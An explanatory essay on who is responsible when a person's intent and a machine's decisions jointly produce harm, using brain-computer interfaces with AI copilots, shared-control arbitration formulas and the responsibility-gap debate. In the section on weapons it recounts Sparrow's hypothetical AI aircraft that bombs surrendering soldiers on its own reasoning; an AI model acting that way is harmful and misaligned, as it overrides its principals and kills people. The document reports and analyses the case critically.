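# Responsibility When Human Intent and Machine Control Are Blended

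## What is a blended action, and what does it mean to be responsible for one?

A blended action is one in which a person's intention determines part of what happens and the decisions a machine makes while carrying it out determine the rest. A driver who supervises an automated car takes part in blended actions, as does a writer who lets a language model finish a sentence. When a blended action does harm, it raises a problem for philosophy and law, because the usual ways of finding the responsible person assume that somebody was in charge of what happened.

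Ordinary tools also shape what people do with them, so talk of a machine's "decisions" needs explaining. A typewriter prints the letter whose key the typist struck. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, describe many AI systems as under-specified, meaning that engineers train them to reach a goal without giving them full instructions for reaching it. As a result, nobody can be quite sure in advance what such a system will do.

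The clearest examples come from neuroethics, the study of the moral questions that brain science and brain technology raise. In these cases, the machine's part in the action begins when it reads the person's intention.

### How a brain–computer interface works

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records brain activity, decodes it and turns it into commands for a device. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (Burwell, Sample and Racine, 2017), a review of the ethical literature, notes that researchers disagree about whether the term includes devices that stimulate the nervous system, such as cochlear implants.

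Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, divide a BCI into four parts. In the first, the user generates a brain signal. In the second, an instrument measures it, commonly by electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Electrodes on the surface of the brain or inside the cortex give a cleaner signal, but they require surgery and may cause scarring around the implant.

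The third part is the decoder, an algorithm that estimates from the recorded activity what the user is trying to do. It picks out the relevant features of the signal and sorts them into categories such as "move left". The estimate is always uncertain, and the user usually cannot see how the algorithm reached it. The fourth part is the output, a command to a wheelchair, a cursor, a spelling program or a robot arm.

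BCIs differ in how much the user does on purpose. With an active BCI, the user deliberately produces a certain brain state, for instance by imagining a hand movement. A reactive BCI presents sights or sounds and measures the brain's response, so a user can, for example, choose a letter by attending to it when it flashes. A passive BCI monitors brain activity in the background and triggers an action when a predefined state occurs. Wolkenstein and colleagues imagine a wheelchair that stops because its BCI detects that the rider feels uneasy. Even if the rider does feel uneasy, they may not have meant to tell the wheelchair to stop.

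For a few people these devices have become part of daily life. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He used an implanted BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years with no researcher present. He communicated 183,060 sentences with it and kept a full-time job. He rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct, which leaves roughly 14,600 sentences that did not get that rating.

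Many BCIs also use shared control, in which the user's commands and the machine's decisions jointly determine the output. Devices that move combine the decoded commands with information from sensors in the surroundings. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* (2022), engineers have mainly used shared control for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and semi-autonomous navigation. In speech BCIs, language models similarly help turn imperfect neural signals into words, and *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (2024) points out that the user cannot control what these models contribute to the output. A copilot is an AI component that goes further by inferring the user's goal and helping to carry it out. Engineers also have to choose an arbitration rule, which sets how much weight the person and the machine each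 get.

### Loops outside and inside the skull

The effects of a BCI can feed back into the brain it reads. Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, distinguish two ways this happens. In one, the loop runs through the outside world. The computer moves a robot arm, the user watches it, and what the user sees changes the brain activity the computer reads next. If the arm drifts left, the user can try to pull it back.

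In the other, the loop stays within the skull. Electrodes record brain activity, an algorithm looks for a pattern, and the device delivers electrical stimulation that alters the activity. Kellmeyer and colleagues discuss implants that detect an epileptic seizure and interrupt it. Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease works the same way, raising and lowering its current as the patient's brain activity changes.

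The difference matters for responsibility because everyone can see a robot arm, whereas stimulation may start and stop without the patient noticing. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) observes that patients with seizure devices also don't consent to each activation. To partly address this, Kellmeyer and colleagues suggest a "traffic light" that shows the patient the current risk of a seizure, so that someone riding a bicycle can get off when the light is yellow. The patient then stays in the loop but has the new burden of acting on the warning.

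Writers use "open loop" and "closed loop" in different ways. For a stimulator, "open loop" means that the current stays as the clinician set it, whatever the brain is doing. The medical review *Brain–Computer Interfaces: The Dawn of a New Era in Disease Treatment* (2026) uses the phrase for one-way control of an outside device. It contrasts this with a system that moved a robot arm for a man with a spinal cord injury and stimulated his sensory cortex to give him touch feedback. Kellmeyer and colleagues would count both as closed, because the user can watch the device. In a narrower sense, a closed-loop device measures brain activity and adjusts its own output in response, without a human setting each step.

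### The kettle

Suppose a man whose arms and legs are paralysed steers a robot arm with an active BCI. A mug and a freshly boiled kettle are on the table in front of him. He imagines reaching forward, and the decoder turns his brain activity into a rough direction. The copilot combines that direction with a camera image of the table, infers that he wants the kettle and completes the movement. The arm grips the handle, lifts the kettle and tips it while carrying it, spilling boiling water on his carer. We don't know whether he wanted the kettle, or whether he could have stopped the arm once it had started.

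The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. According to *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), a news release from UCLA's engineering school, researchers at the university paired an EEG decoder with an AI copilot that used a camera to infer what the user was trying to do. Four people tested it, one of them paralysed from the waist down. His task was to move four blocks to new positions with a robot arm. He finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review of the field, puts his success rate on the arm task with the copilot at 93%.

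Researchers have since tested household tasks. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), 18 healthy volunteers used a robot arm to drink, open a drawer and operate an oven. They selected an object by looking at it and triggered the action by imagining a movement. These are feasibility results, because dropped blocks are harmless and healthy volunteers are not the people who will depend on such an arm. But operating an oven is close to handling a kettle, where a mistake could burn someone.

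### What "responsible" can mean

Asking who is responsible for the carer's burns combines several questions. Porter and colleagues separate them using a classification that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The least demanding sense is causal responsibility, which means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues propose that something is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The man's brain activity meets this test, since in these circumstances the arm would have stayed still without it. The copilot's inference and the act of whoever boiled the water also meet it.

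Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone blameworthy for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They certainly caused the explosion, but they may not be to blame for it.

Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and it depends on what the person intended, knew or controlled. Porter and colleagues hold that a person deserves blame only if the harm came from their voluntary agency and they failed to meet a moral duty or to show the care and respect that others could expect of them.

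Answerability requires less. A person is answerable for what happened if others may rightly demand reasons from them, whether or not blame follows. Duff (2007), in *Answering for Crime*, separates answerability from liability and treats it as a relation between people, in which one answers to those with the standing to call one to account. The scalded carer has that standing if anyone does. Someone who had knocked the kettle over while pulling a child out of the way would still owe the carer an explanation, and would have a good one. Philosophers use the word differently. For Kiener, whose view is summarised in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024), it means an obligation to explain and justify conduct, whereas David Shoemaker ties it to the agent's evaluative judgements, roughly what the agent took to count for and against acting.

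Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear punishment. It often follows fault. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of the kind the duty covers. But the law can require compensation without fault. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product even if it was not careless, and under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for an employee's wrong.

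Finally, a person can have a responsibility in the sense of a duty to prevent harm, which exists before anything has gone wrong. Porter and colleagues call this role-responsibility, and they argue that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and compatible with the holder's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is having to take over an automated vehicle instantly. Similarly, a carer told to press an emergency stop formally has a duty, but whether it is fair depends on whether the carer can press the stop before the arm tips a kettle.

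### The control condition and the epistemic condition

Blame has two standard requirements. The control condition is that the person had enough control over the action to be responsible for it. The epistemic condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what the action would bring about. Both reflect a concern with fairness, since blame and sanctions are a burden, and it would be unfair to impose them on someone who did not know what they were doing or could not control it. *Owning Decisions* (2024) traces this concern to the philosopher Gary Watson.

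Philosophers have long disagreed about how much control responsibility requires. On one view, the person must have been able to do otherwise, and Porter and colleagues adopt a practical version of this. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead require what they call guidance control, which means that the action must come from the person's own decision-making process and that process must be responsive to reasons. Suppose the copilot would have gone for the kettle whatever the man did, but the man steered the arm there himself because he wanted tea. He lacked control over the arm's taking the kettle on the first view, but may well have had it on the second.

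The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the condition with a case in a gym. John presses a wall button that starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing in the relevant sense. He might also have been unaware that the act was wrong, that it could injure someone, or that he had an alternative. Philosophers disagree about which of these kinds of ignorance excuse him.

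They also disagree about how precise John's foresight must be. Some hold that he must have believed that Mary might break her arm, others that he need only have believed that someone might get hurt. The difference matters a good deal for machines that learn, because a developer can nearly always foresee that a robot arm might injure somebody but can seldom foresee the particular injury.

Ignorance does not always excuse. If a sign above the button read "Caution: activates treadmill" and John never looked at it, most philosophers would say that he is blameworthy for his ignorance and can therefore be blamed for the fall. A developer who never tested a copilot with hot liquids might be in a similar position. Some philosophers argue that ignorance excuses unless it is culpable, and that it is culpable only if the person earlier did something they knew was wrong. On this view, blame must always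 trace back to knowing wrongdoing, which may be rare.

### The candidates

Harm from computer systems is rarely one person's doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, bad interface design and inadequate follow-up of accident reports all played a part. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she had learned to ignore them. When many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to say who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

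The kettle case also involves many parties. The table lists what each may have controlled and known, which are the facts needed to apply the two conditions.

| Party | What they may have controlled | What they may have known |
|---|---|---|
| User | The brain signal; perhaps a command to stop | What he wanted; how often the arm had misread him before |
| Carer | Where the kettle stood; whether to stay within reach of the arm | That the water was hot; how the arm usually moved |
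| Clinician | The choice of device, its calibration and the user's training | How reliably this user could operate it |
| Developer | The design of the decoder and copilot, and the rule for mixing their commands with the user's | Error rates in testing; which objects the tests left out |
| Manufacturer | The finished product, its safeguards and its warnings | Complaints and accidents among other customers |
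| Regulator | The conditions for putting the device on the market | The safety evidence that the company submitted |

The copilot is not among the candidates for responsibility, although it was a cause. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, because these systems cannot choose to act otherwise, or legally responsible, because no legal system treats them as persons. Most philosophers agree that present computers are not morally responsible agents. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders propose a middle position in which an artificial agent can be "accountable", meaning that people may correct or delete it, without being responsible.

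Several parties may be responsible at once, in different senses and for different things. A developer might be to blame for a design decision, a manufacturer liable for the injury, and the user answerable to the carer for reaching at all. It is also possible that none of them had both the control and the knowledge that blame requires, which Andreas Matthias described in 2004 as a "responsibility gap".

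## How does a machine mix its own decisions with a person's commands?

Whether the man in the kettle case had control over the arm depends on what the copilot did with his commands. In one common arrangement, the machine predicts the user's goal, calculates a movement towards it and averages that with the user's commanded movement. Some systems instead let the user steer up to a certain point before taking over, while others wait for the user to choose a goal and then do the rest.

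### From a noisy signal to a guessed goal

The brain signals that the machine receives are unreliable. The skull and the fluid around the brain weaken and blur cortical activity before it reaches the scalp. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the signal also shifts with the user's fatigue, attention and mood. Even electrodes in the cortex produce erratic commands, and their signals deteriorate as the implant ages.

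Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, built a robot arm that combined its own decisions with a user's commands, and tested it with two people who had brain implants and whose arms and legs were paralysed. Every 20 or 30 milliseconds, software counted how often the activity on each electrode crossed a threshold. A decoder turned these counts, smoothed over a little under half a second, into four numbers: the speed of the robot hand in each of three directions, and the speed at which its fingers opened or closed. The users could not command the wrist to turn, so the machine had to control that movement. The system used a depth camera to match the shapes on the table to stored models of objects, each with a list of suitable grasps.

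The copilot then has to guess which object the user is heading for. Muelling and colleagues used Bayes' rule, which here takes the form

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each goal before the hand has moved. The term before it measures how well a goal would explain the path. Muelling and colleagues assumed that people take fairly efficient routes, so a path's probability falls exponentially with the length of its detour. The detour is the distance travelled so far plus the distance left to the goal, minus the direct distance from the start to the goal.

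Suppose the kettle and the mug are each 40 cm from where the hand started. The hand has travelled 20 cm and is now 22 cm from the kettle and 30 cm from the mug. If the man wants the kettle, he has made a detour of 2 cm, and if he wants the mug, one of 10 cm. If the likelihood falls by a factor of e for every 10 cm of detour, the two likelihoods are e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82 and e^−1 ≈ 0.37. With equal priors, which Muelling and colleagues used, the probability that he wants the kettle is 69%. If the engineers had instead given the mug a prior of 75% because the man reaches for it three times as often, the same movement would give the kettle a probability of only 43%, and the copilot would reach for the mug.

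These probabilities always add up to 100% across the objects on the machine's list, so if the man was reaching for a spoon that the camera had missed, the kettle and the mug would still share the 100%.

The method can work well when the list is complete. One of the two users had to grasp whichever of two blocks the experimenter named and succeeded in 32 of 36 attempts. Only one of the four failures came from a wrong guess about the goal.

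### The blending rule

Once the copilot has a goal, it computes a command of its own, in the simplest case a step straight towards the object. Arbitration combines this with the user's command. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula, a weighted sum:

u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_machine

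Here u is the command that actually moves the arm, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the user has full control, and at 1 the machine does. (Some papers, including Muelling and colleagues', define α the other way round.)

Suppose the man wants the mug on his right and commands (1, 0), while the copilot has selected the kettle straight ahead and issues (0, 1). With α at 0.7, the arm moves along 0.3 · (1, 0) + 0.7 · (0, 1) = (0.3, 0.7), about 67 degrees from the direction he commanded. Without his command, the arm would have gone straight for the kettle, but anyone watching would still say it was going for the kettle. If he now commands it straight back, (0, −1), it still advances at 0.4 of full speed. As long as α stays above 0.5, he can slow the arm but cannot reverse it with a command as strong as the machine's.

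An average can also be worse than either command alone, as *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) points out. If the user steers left around a vase and the machine steers right, the average steers into the vase.

Many systems vary α, the machine's share of control, from moment to moment. They usually raise it with the machine's "confidence", a score for how likely it is to have guessed the user's goal correctly. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, scored each object by how well the user's command agreed with a movement towards it (weighted 0.3) and how close the hand already was to it (weighted 0.7). They capped α at 0.8 so that the user always kept some influence. Muelling and colleagues based their score on the hand's progress towards the goal. They set a minimum share for the user and raised the user's share when the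 user's and machine's commands differed sharply, so that the user could break away.

When the confidence score depends on how close the hand is to an object, the copilot's own pull raises the score by bringing the hand nearer, and the higher score then strengthens the pull. In Belsare and colleagues' formula, if the hand has reached the wrong object, a user who pushes directly away from it at full strength lowers the score only from 1.0 to 0.4.

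Other designs give more weight to disagreement. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), control shifts back to the person when even the most likely goal doesn't explain their input. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a rule that gives the person more control when their command diverges from the machine's, when the machine is in an unfamiliar situation, or when the person pushes harder. This rule seems better suited to a joystick than to EEG, because a hard push the other way is good evidence of disagreement. With EEG, a strong opposing signal might just be noise, which the copilot was added to suppress.

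Blending can still greatly help people who can't manage unaided. Muelling and colleagues had two users lift blocks and a ball onto a raised surface, and neither user knew whether assistance was on. One succeeded in 13 of 15 trials with assistance and in none of 15 without it. The other couldn't grasp any object unaided, but with assistance grasped an object in 13 of 15 trials and completed the task in about 60% of those.

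### When the machine is confident and wrong

Belsare and colleagues asked 18 people to use a joystick-controlled arm to grasp an object that stood behind and between two others. They gave one version of the assistance software the positions of the two front objects but not of the target. Because the target was so close to the other two, the software always had high confidence in a wrong goal. The arm swung from one front object to the other while the user tried to push past them, and one participant concluded that it was stuck in "an infinite loop".

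On a seven-point scale, participants rated their frustration at 1.61 with the joystick alone and 5.28 with this assistance, while their trust fell from 4.33 to 2.06. They were also slower with the assistance, and none preferred it. They could reach the target only because α was capped. A third version used a camera on the robot's wrist to find the objects, and frustration dropped to 2.11. Both assisted versions blended commands in the same way, so the problems came from the incomplete list of goals.

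Engineers can't remove the problem simply by making the copilot more cautious. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes a choice between "timid" assistance, which helps only when the machine is very confident, and aggressive assistance, which users end up fighting when it is wrong. Both depend on a noisy confidence score. (Brain-to-text systems, which combine a decoder with a language model, have a similar weakness: *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* reports that their scores do not reliably separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.)

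People also differ in how much help they want. Three of the 18 participants in Belsare and colleagues' study preferred the joystick without assistance in every task, including one in which the assistance had perfect information.

### Switching, choosing and stopping

Systems that blend a person's commands with the machine's also contain rules that don't average the two. In Muelling and colleagues' robotic arm, the software blocked a command to close the hand until the hand was in position. Once the hand held something, it kept squeezing until the user sent a strong signal to let go.

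Their rule for pouring is directly relevant to the kettle case. When the arm brought a can or a glass up to a bowl, the commands that had been moving the hand through space began to tilt it instead. An experienced operator with a game controller poured successfully in all ten tests. But a user who did not notice the change could tip a container while trying to move it.

Another arrangement is control switching, in which either the person or the machine has full control at any moment. The machine may take over when its confidence in the goal is high, or only when the user's command would lead to something unsafe. This is the blending formula with α always equal to either 0 or 1.

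In a third arrangement, the user only picks a goal. A certain brain signal triggers a movement that the machine carries out from start to finish. According to *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, such systems can outperform direct brain control, yet users preferred to have more control. It is at least clear what the user commanded, but a command like "fetch the kettle" doesn't specify how fast the machine should carry the kettle or how close to the carer.

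Shared control is easy to overlook. Only 18 of the papers covered by *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* explicitly discussed it, but in many of the others, the user gave a high-level command and an exoskeleton or robot arm used its own sensors to carry it out.

At the most automated end of the range, the user can only stop the machine. For someone who relies on a BCI, the stop command may also have to be decoded from brain signals, which makes it as prone to error as any other command.

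### How the UCLA copilots worked

The kettle case resembles a UCLA experiment published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025 as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. Only one of the experiment's four participants was paralysed. The researchers had also tested two other paralysed people for a day each, but attempted leg movements did not change their EEG enough to decode well, and they did not pursue other kinds of signal. The results therefore describe people whose EEG suited the method.

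In the 2024 preprint *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, the decoder combined a convolutional neural network, which finds patterns in the EEG, with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It output a two-dimensional velocity. During training, the researchers showed prompts such as "left leg" at unrelated positions on the screen, which kept the network from relying on eye movements instead of the intended leg movement.

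In the first task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets around a circle and had to hold it on each for half a second. The copilot was another neural network, trained over 1.2 million steps of reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. It raised the paralysed participant's rate of hitting targets 3.9-fold, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

The copilot for the robot arm followed a much simpler rule. The participant's decoded commands moved the hand horizontally above the table, while the software set its height and lowered it as it approached a block. The arm copilot used control switching for grasping and release. When the hand came within 2.54 cm of the centre of an available block or target, the arm picked up or put down the block without any further command.

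UCLA Samueli describes the AI as inferring what users intend. In four of the paralysed participant's seven attempts at the four-block task, the arm checked both how close each object was to the hand and which object best matched the direction he was commanding. In those attempts, it twice failed to put a block down on a target it had reached and once picked up the wrong block. In the other three, it used distance alone, treating whatever lay under the hand as the goal. That is reasonable when the blocks are 12 to 14 cm apart. On a crowded kitchen table, the arm might grip a kettle because the hand passed within an inch of it on the way to a mug.

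In a shorter task with a single block, the copilot raised the four participants' combined successes from 25 to 73 out of 112 trials. The paralysed participant's successes rose from 0 to 10 out of 32. His success rate with the copilot was still far below the 93% that *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports for him on the arm task. This may be because the four-block task, which he could not complete unaided, let him pick up a misplaced block and try again, whereas a single-block trial ended when he put the block down.

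In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández called the study a preliminary proof of concept, with one patient, no control group and tasks unlike those of daily life. He also wrote that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user", which is hard to accept for the last inch of the arm's movement.

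### How much to automate

Two studies from 2026 compared several ways of dividing control on the same task. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 30 healthy volunteers worked in pairs to serve themselves food and drink with two robots in a simulated kitchen. At the lowest level of automation, they drove the robot by looking at direction controls, selected an object by looking at it and chose an action by imagining a movement. At the middle level, they looked at a place and the robot drove there itself. At the highest level, they chose a meal and a drink using EEG, and the robot did everything else.

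The pairs completed 13.3% of the tasks at the lowest level, 80.0% at the middle level and 66.7% at the highest. With only 15 attempts per level, the last two figures amount to 12 and 10 successes, so they don't show that shared control is more reliable than full automation. It might be, though, because it limited the effect of decoding errors. In offline tests, the EEG decoder picked the right one of two options only 59% of the time. At the middle level, the eye tracker had already selected the object, so a decoding error could only produce the wrong action on the right object. At the highest level, an error could produce the wrong meal. Full automation might have done better if users had chosen their meals with the eye tracker.

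Full automation was also much faster. Successful runs took 151 seconds on average, compared with 425 at the middle level and 483 at the lowest. Users spent 17 seconds giving commands, compared with 143 at the middle level and 250 at the lowest. They reported the least workload with full automation and generally preferred it. Their ratings of how much they felt in control varied with the level of automation, but no two levels differed significantly.

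The volunteers could reject an EEG choice by clenching their jaw before the robot acted, and the software recognised clenches with 96% accuracy. But the robot then carried out the other option, so volunteers could not use a clench to reject both. After a failed attempt to pick something up or put it down, the simulation also returned the object to a suitable starting position, which would not happen in a real kitchen.

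In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) studied operators who had full use of their hands. Eleven radiologists and two medical students steered a guidewire through a 3D-printed model of a patient's arteries, along part of the route that doctors take to remove a clot after a stroke. The operator can only turn the wire or slide it forwards and back, so control could be divided cleanly between person and machine.

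| Arrangement | Who turned the wire | Who slid the wire | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Clinician | Clinician | 100% |
| Through the robot, no AI | Clinician | Clinician | 95% |
| AI advice on a screen | Clinician | Clinician | 92–97% |
| AI turns | AI | Clinician | 92–97% |
| AI slides | Clinician | AI | 38% |
| AI takes over for a fixed stretch | Each in turn | Each in turn | 92% |
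| AI takes over when the clinician chooses | Each in turn | Each in turn | 97% |
| Full autonomy | AI | AI | 23% |

Every arrangement with AI used the same model, which Fischer and colleagues had trained entirely in simulation. It succeeded 81% of the time there, but its success rate collapsed on a physical wire. Most of the shared arrangements made up for this drop, but none clearly improved on controlling the robot without AI, and eight of the eleven radiologists ranked working by hand first. The study is therefore better evidence that people can compensate for an unreliable AI than that they benefit from its help.

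In both arrangements that split the controls, the AI had one of the two, but success fell below 40% when the AI controlled sliding. The AI could push the wire forward before the clinician had finished turning it, and the wire then got trapped in the wrong artery. When the AI did the turning, the clinician could wait to push the wire until the tip pointed the right way. How much of an action each party controls may therefore matter less than who controls the step that is hard to undo, which in the kettle case is the tilt.

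When clinicians handed over whole stretches, the AI acted only while they held down a button. This let them choose when to delegate and stop the AI quickly. Where they released the button suggests that they often did so after the wire had entered a wrong branch. A paralysed user may be unable to hold a button and might have to sustain a brain signal instead, which a decoder like the one in Douglas and colleagues' kitchen study would often misread.

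Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, propose moving beyond decoding simple commands to "brain–agent collaboration", in which AI agents that use large language models would interpret complex mental states and act as active partners in a task. They hope to overcome the low data rates and lengthy calibration of present BCIs, and they call for reliable models and a robust framework for collaboration. Such an agent could save the user a great deal of effort, but it would also have to decide more on its own. When a man commands (1, 0), we can compare his command with where the arm went. If an agent infers that he is thirsty, starts making tea and spills the water, there may be no command to compare with what it did.

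## Why might no one be responsible, and is that conclusion sound?

According to the responsibility gap argument, nobody may have enough control over a learning machine, or foresee its behavior well enough, to be blamed for the harm it causes. Most philosophers who have debated this argument since 2004 had in mind machines that act alone, such as weapons and driverless cars. In a blended action, a person is also steering, so it is much harder to claim that nobody has enough control.

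### The argument from learning machines

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. A manual describes how a machine will behave, which lets the operator take over control from the manufacturer. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

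Sometimes no one is responsible for an accident. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss. Matthias therefore accepts that accidents without a culprit already happen, but he worries that learning machines will cause more and more of them.

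In his next version of the case, the vehicle photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole again. The technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and relied on records the vehicle made on Mars. Matthias gives two similar examples. In one, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. In the other, a robot dog learns that galloping uses less battery power and runs into a child.

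In numbered steps, the argument is this:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control its behaviour well enough, because that behaviour depends partly on what it learns in use.
3. Its operators cannot either, because it acts without their commands, and often too fast or on too much information for them to supervise it.
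4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore, for some of the harm that such machines do, there is nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

Matthias mostly discusses the makers. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct a faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. If it also learns by trial and error in use, making mistakes is part of how it works. He more or less assumes that the machine cannot be responsible.

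The premise about makers fits some machines better than others. If a machine stops learning before it goes on sale, its makers can at least test the version that customers will use. Some behaviour isn't learned. The UCLA engineers, for instance, wrote the rule for gripping blocks, and could have worked out when the machine would pick up the wrong thing. But a copilot that kept adapting to its user at home would be much closer to Matthias's lift.

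Matthias argues in a footnote that statistics don't answer the question of responsibility, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their optimum, this guarantees nothing about a particular lift. That seems too quick, since a developer who knows that a robotic arm grips the wrong object once in 50 attempts can decide whether to allow it near boiling water without knowing which attempt will fail. Much of the later debate is about whether this kind of foresight is enough for blame.

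### The argument applied to weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft directed by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI has registered the surrender and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did the same, it would be a war crime.

Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, or the AI itself could be held responsible. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer took a risk, as an officer who fires long-range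 artillery does. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice. He argues that we could hold the AI responsible only if we could punish it, which would require it to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy.

He then adds the premise that fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons. Matthias instead thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws to them.

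Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on AI, argues that this comparison undermines his conclusion. If a child soldier kills civilians, most people would hold the officer who armed the child responsible, even though the officer lacked control. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013), also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that the military chain of command already spreads responsibility across its ranks.

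Only part of Sparrow's argument applies to the kettle case. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were still like artillery, and a copilot that completes a grasp is much closer to those weapons than to an AI with its own reasons for killing prisoners. His premise about just war has no obvious counterpart in a kitchen either, since hospitals use many devices that may injure someone without anyone being at fault. But he also says that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why the deaths happened, and the scalded carer could claim the same entitlement.

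### What a person at the controls changes

Shared control changes the premise that the operator lacked control. Matthias clears the technician because no command from Earth sent the vehicle into the hole. The man with the robot arm did send commands, and they influenced where the arm went, so we have to ask how much control he had and when. For instance, he might have been able to steer the arm away from the kettle early in the reach, but not to stop the tilt once the hand had closed on the handle.

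It also slightly weakens the premise about makers. If the man could not pull the arm back because the machine's share of control stayed at 0.7, engineers had chosen an arbitration rule that allowed this, and its effect was easy to predict.

Matthias considered whether a human supervisor would close the gap. One could require a pathologist to check every cancer diagnosis a machine makes, but he replies that the machine is meant for places that have no pathologist. That reply doesn't apply directly to a robot arm, because its user is always present. A related reply does apply, since a user who could reliably correct all of the arm's mistakes would hardly need a copilot.

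Sparrow makes a similar point about fighter pilots. A pilot may make the final decision on whether to fire while relying on a display in which an AI has already marked other aircraft as friends or enemies. If the display is wrong, it is unclear whether we can still hold the pilot responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* takes a milder view of a comparable case, in which a soldier orders a drone to fire, but a manufacturing fault has made it identify the wrong man. The chapter suggests that most people would think the soldier less responsible than if he had used a pistol, but still responsible to some degree.

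If responsibility can shrink in this way, a gap can be partial. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility our theories let us assign and how much is warranted by robust intuitions. Suppose the man deserves slight blame for reaching while his carer stood so close, and nobody else deserves any. He is then responsible, but slight blame may seem too little for a serious burn. This definition suits blended actions well, but it relies on our sense of how much blame is enough, which may depend more on how bad the burn was than on what anyone did.

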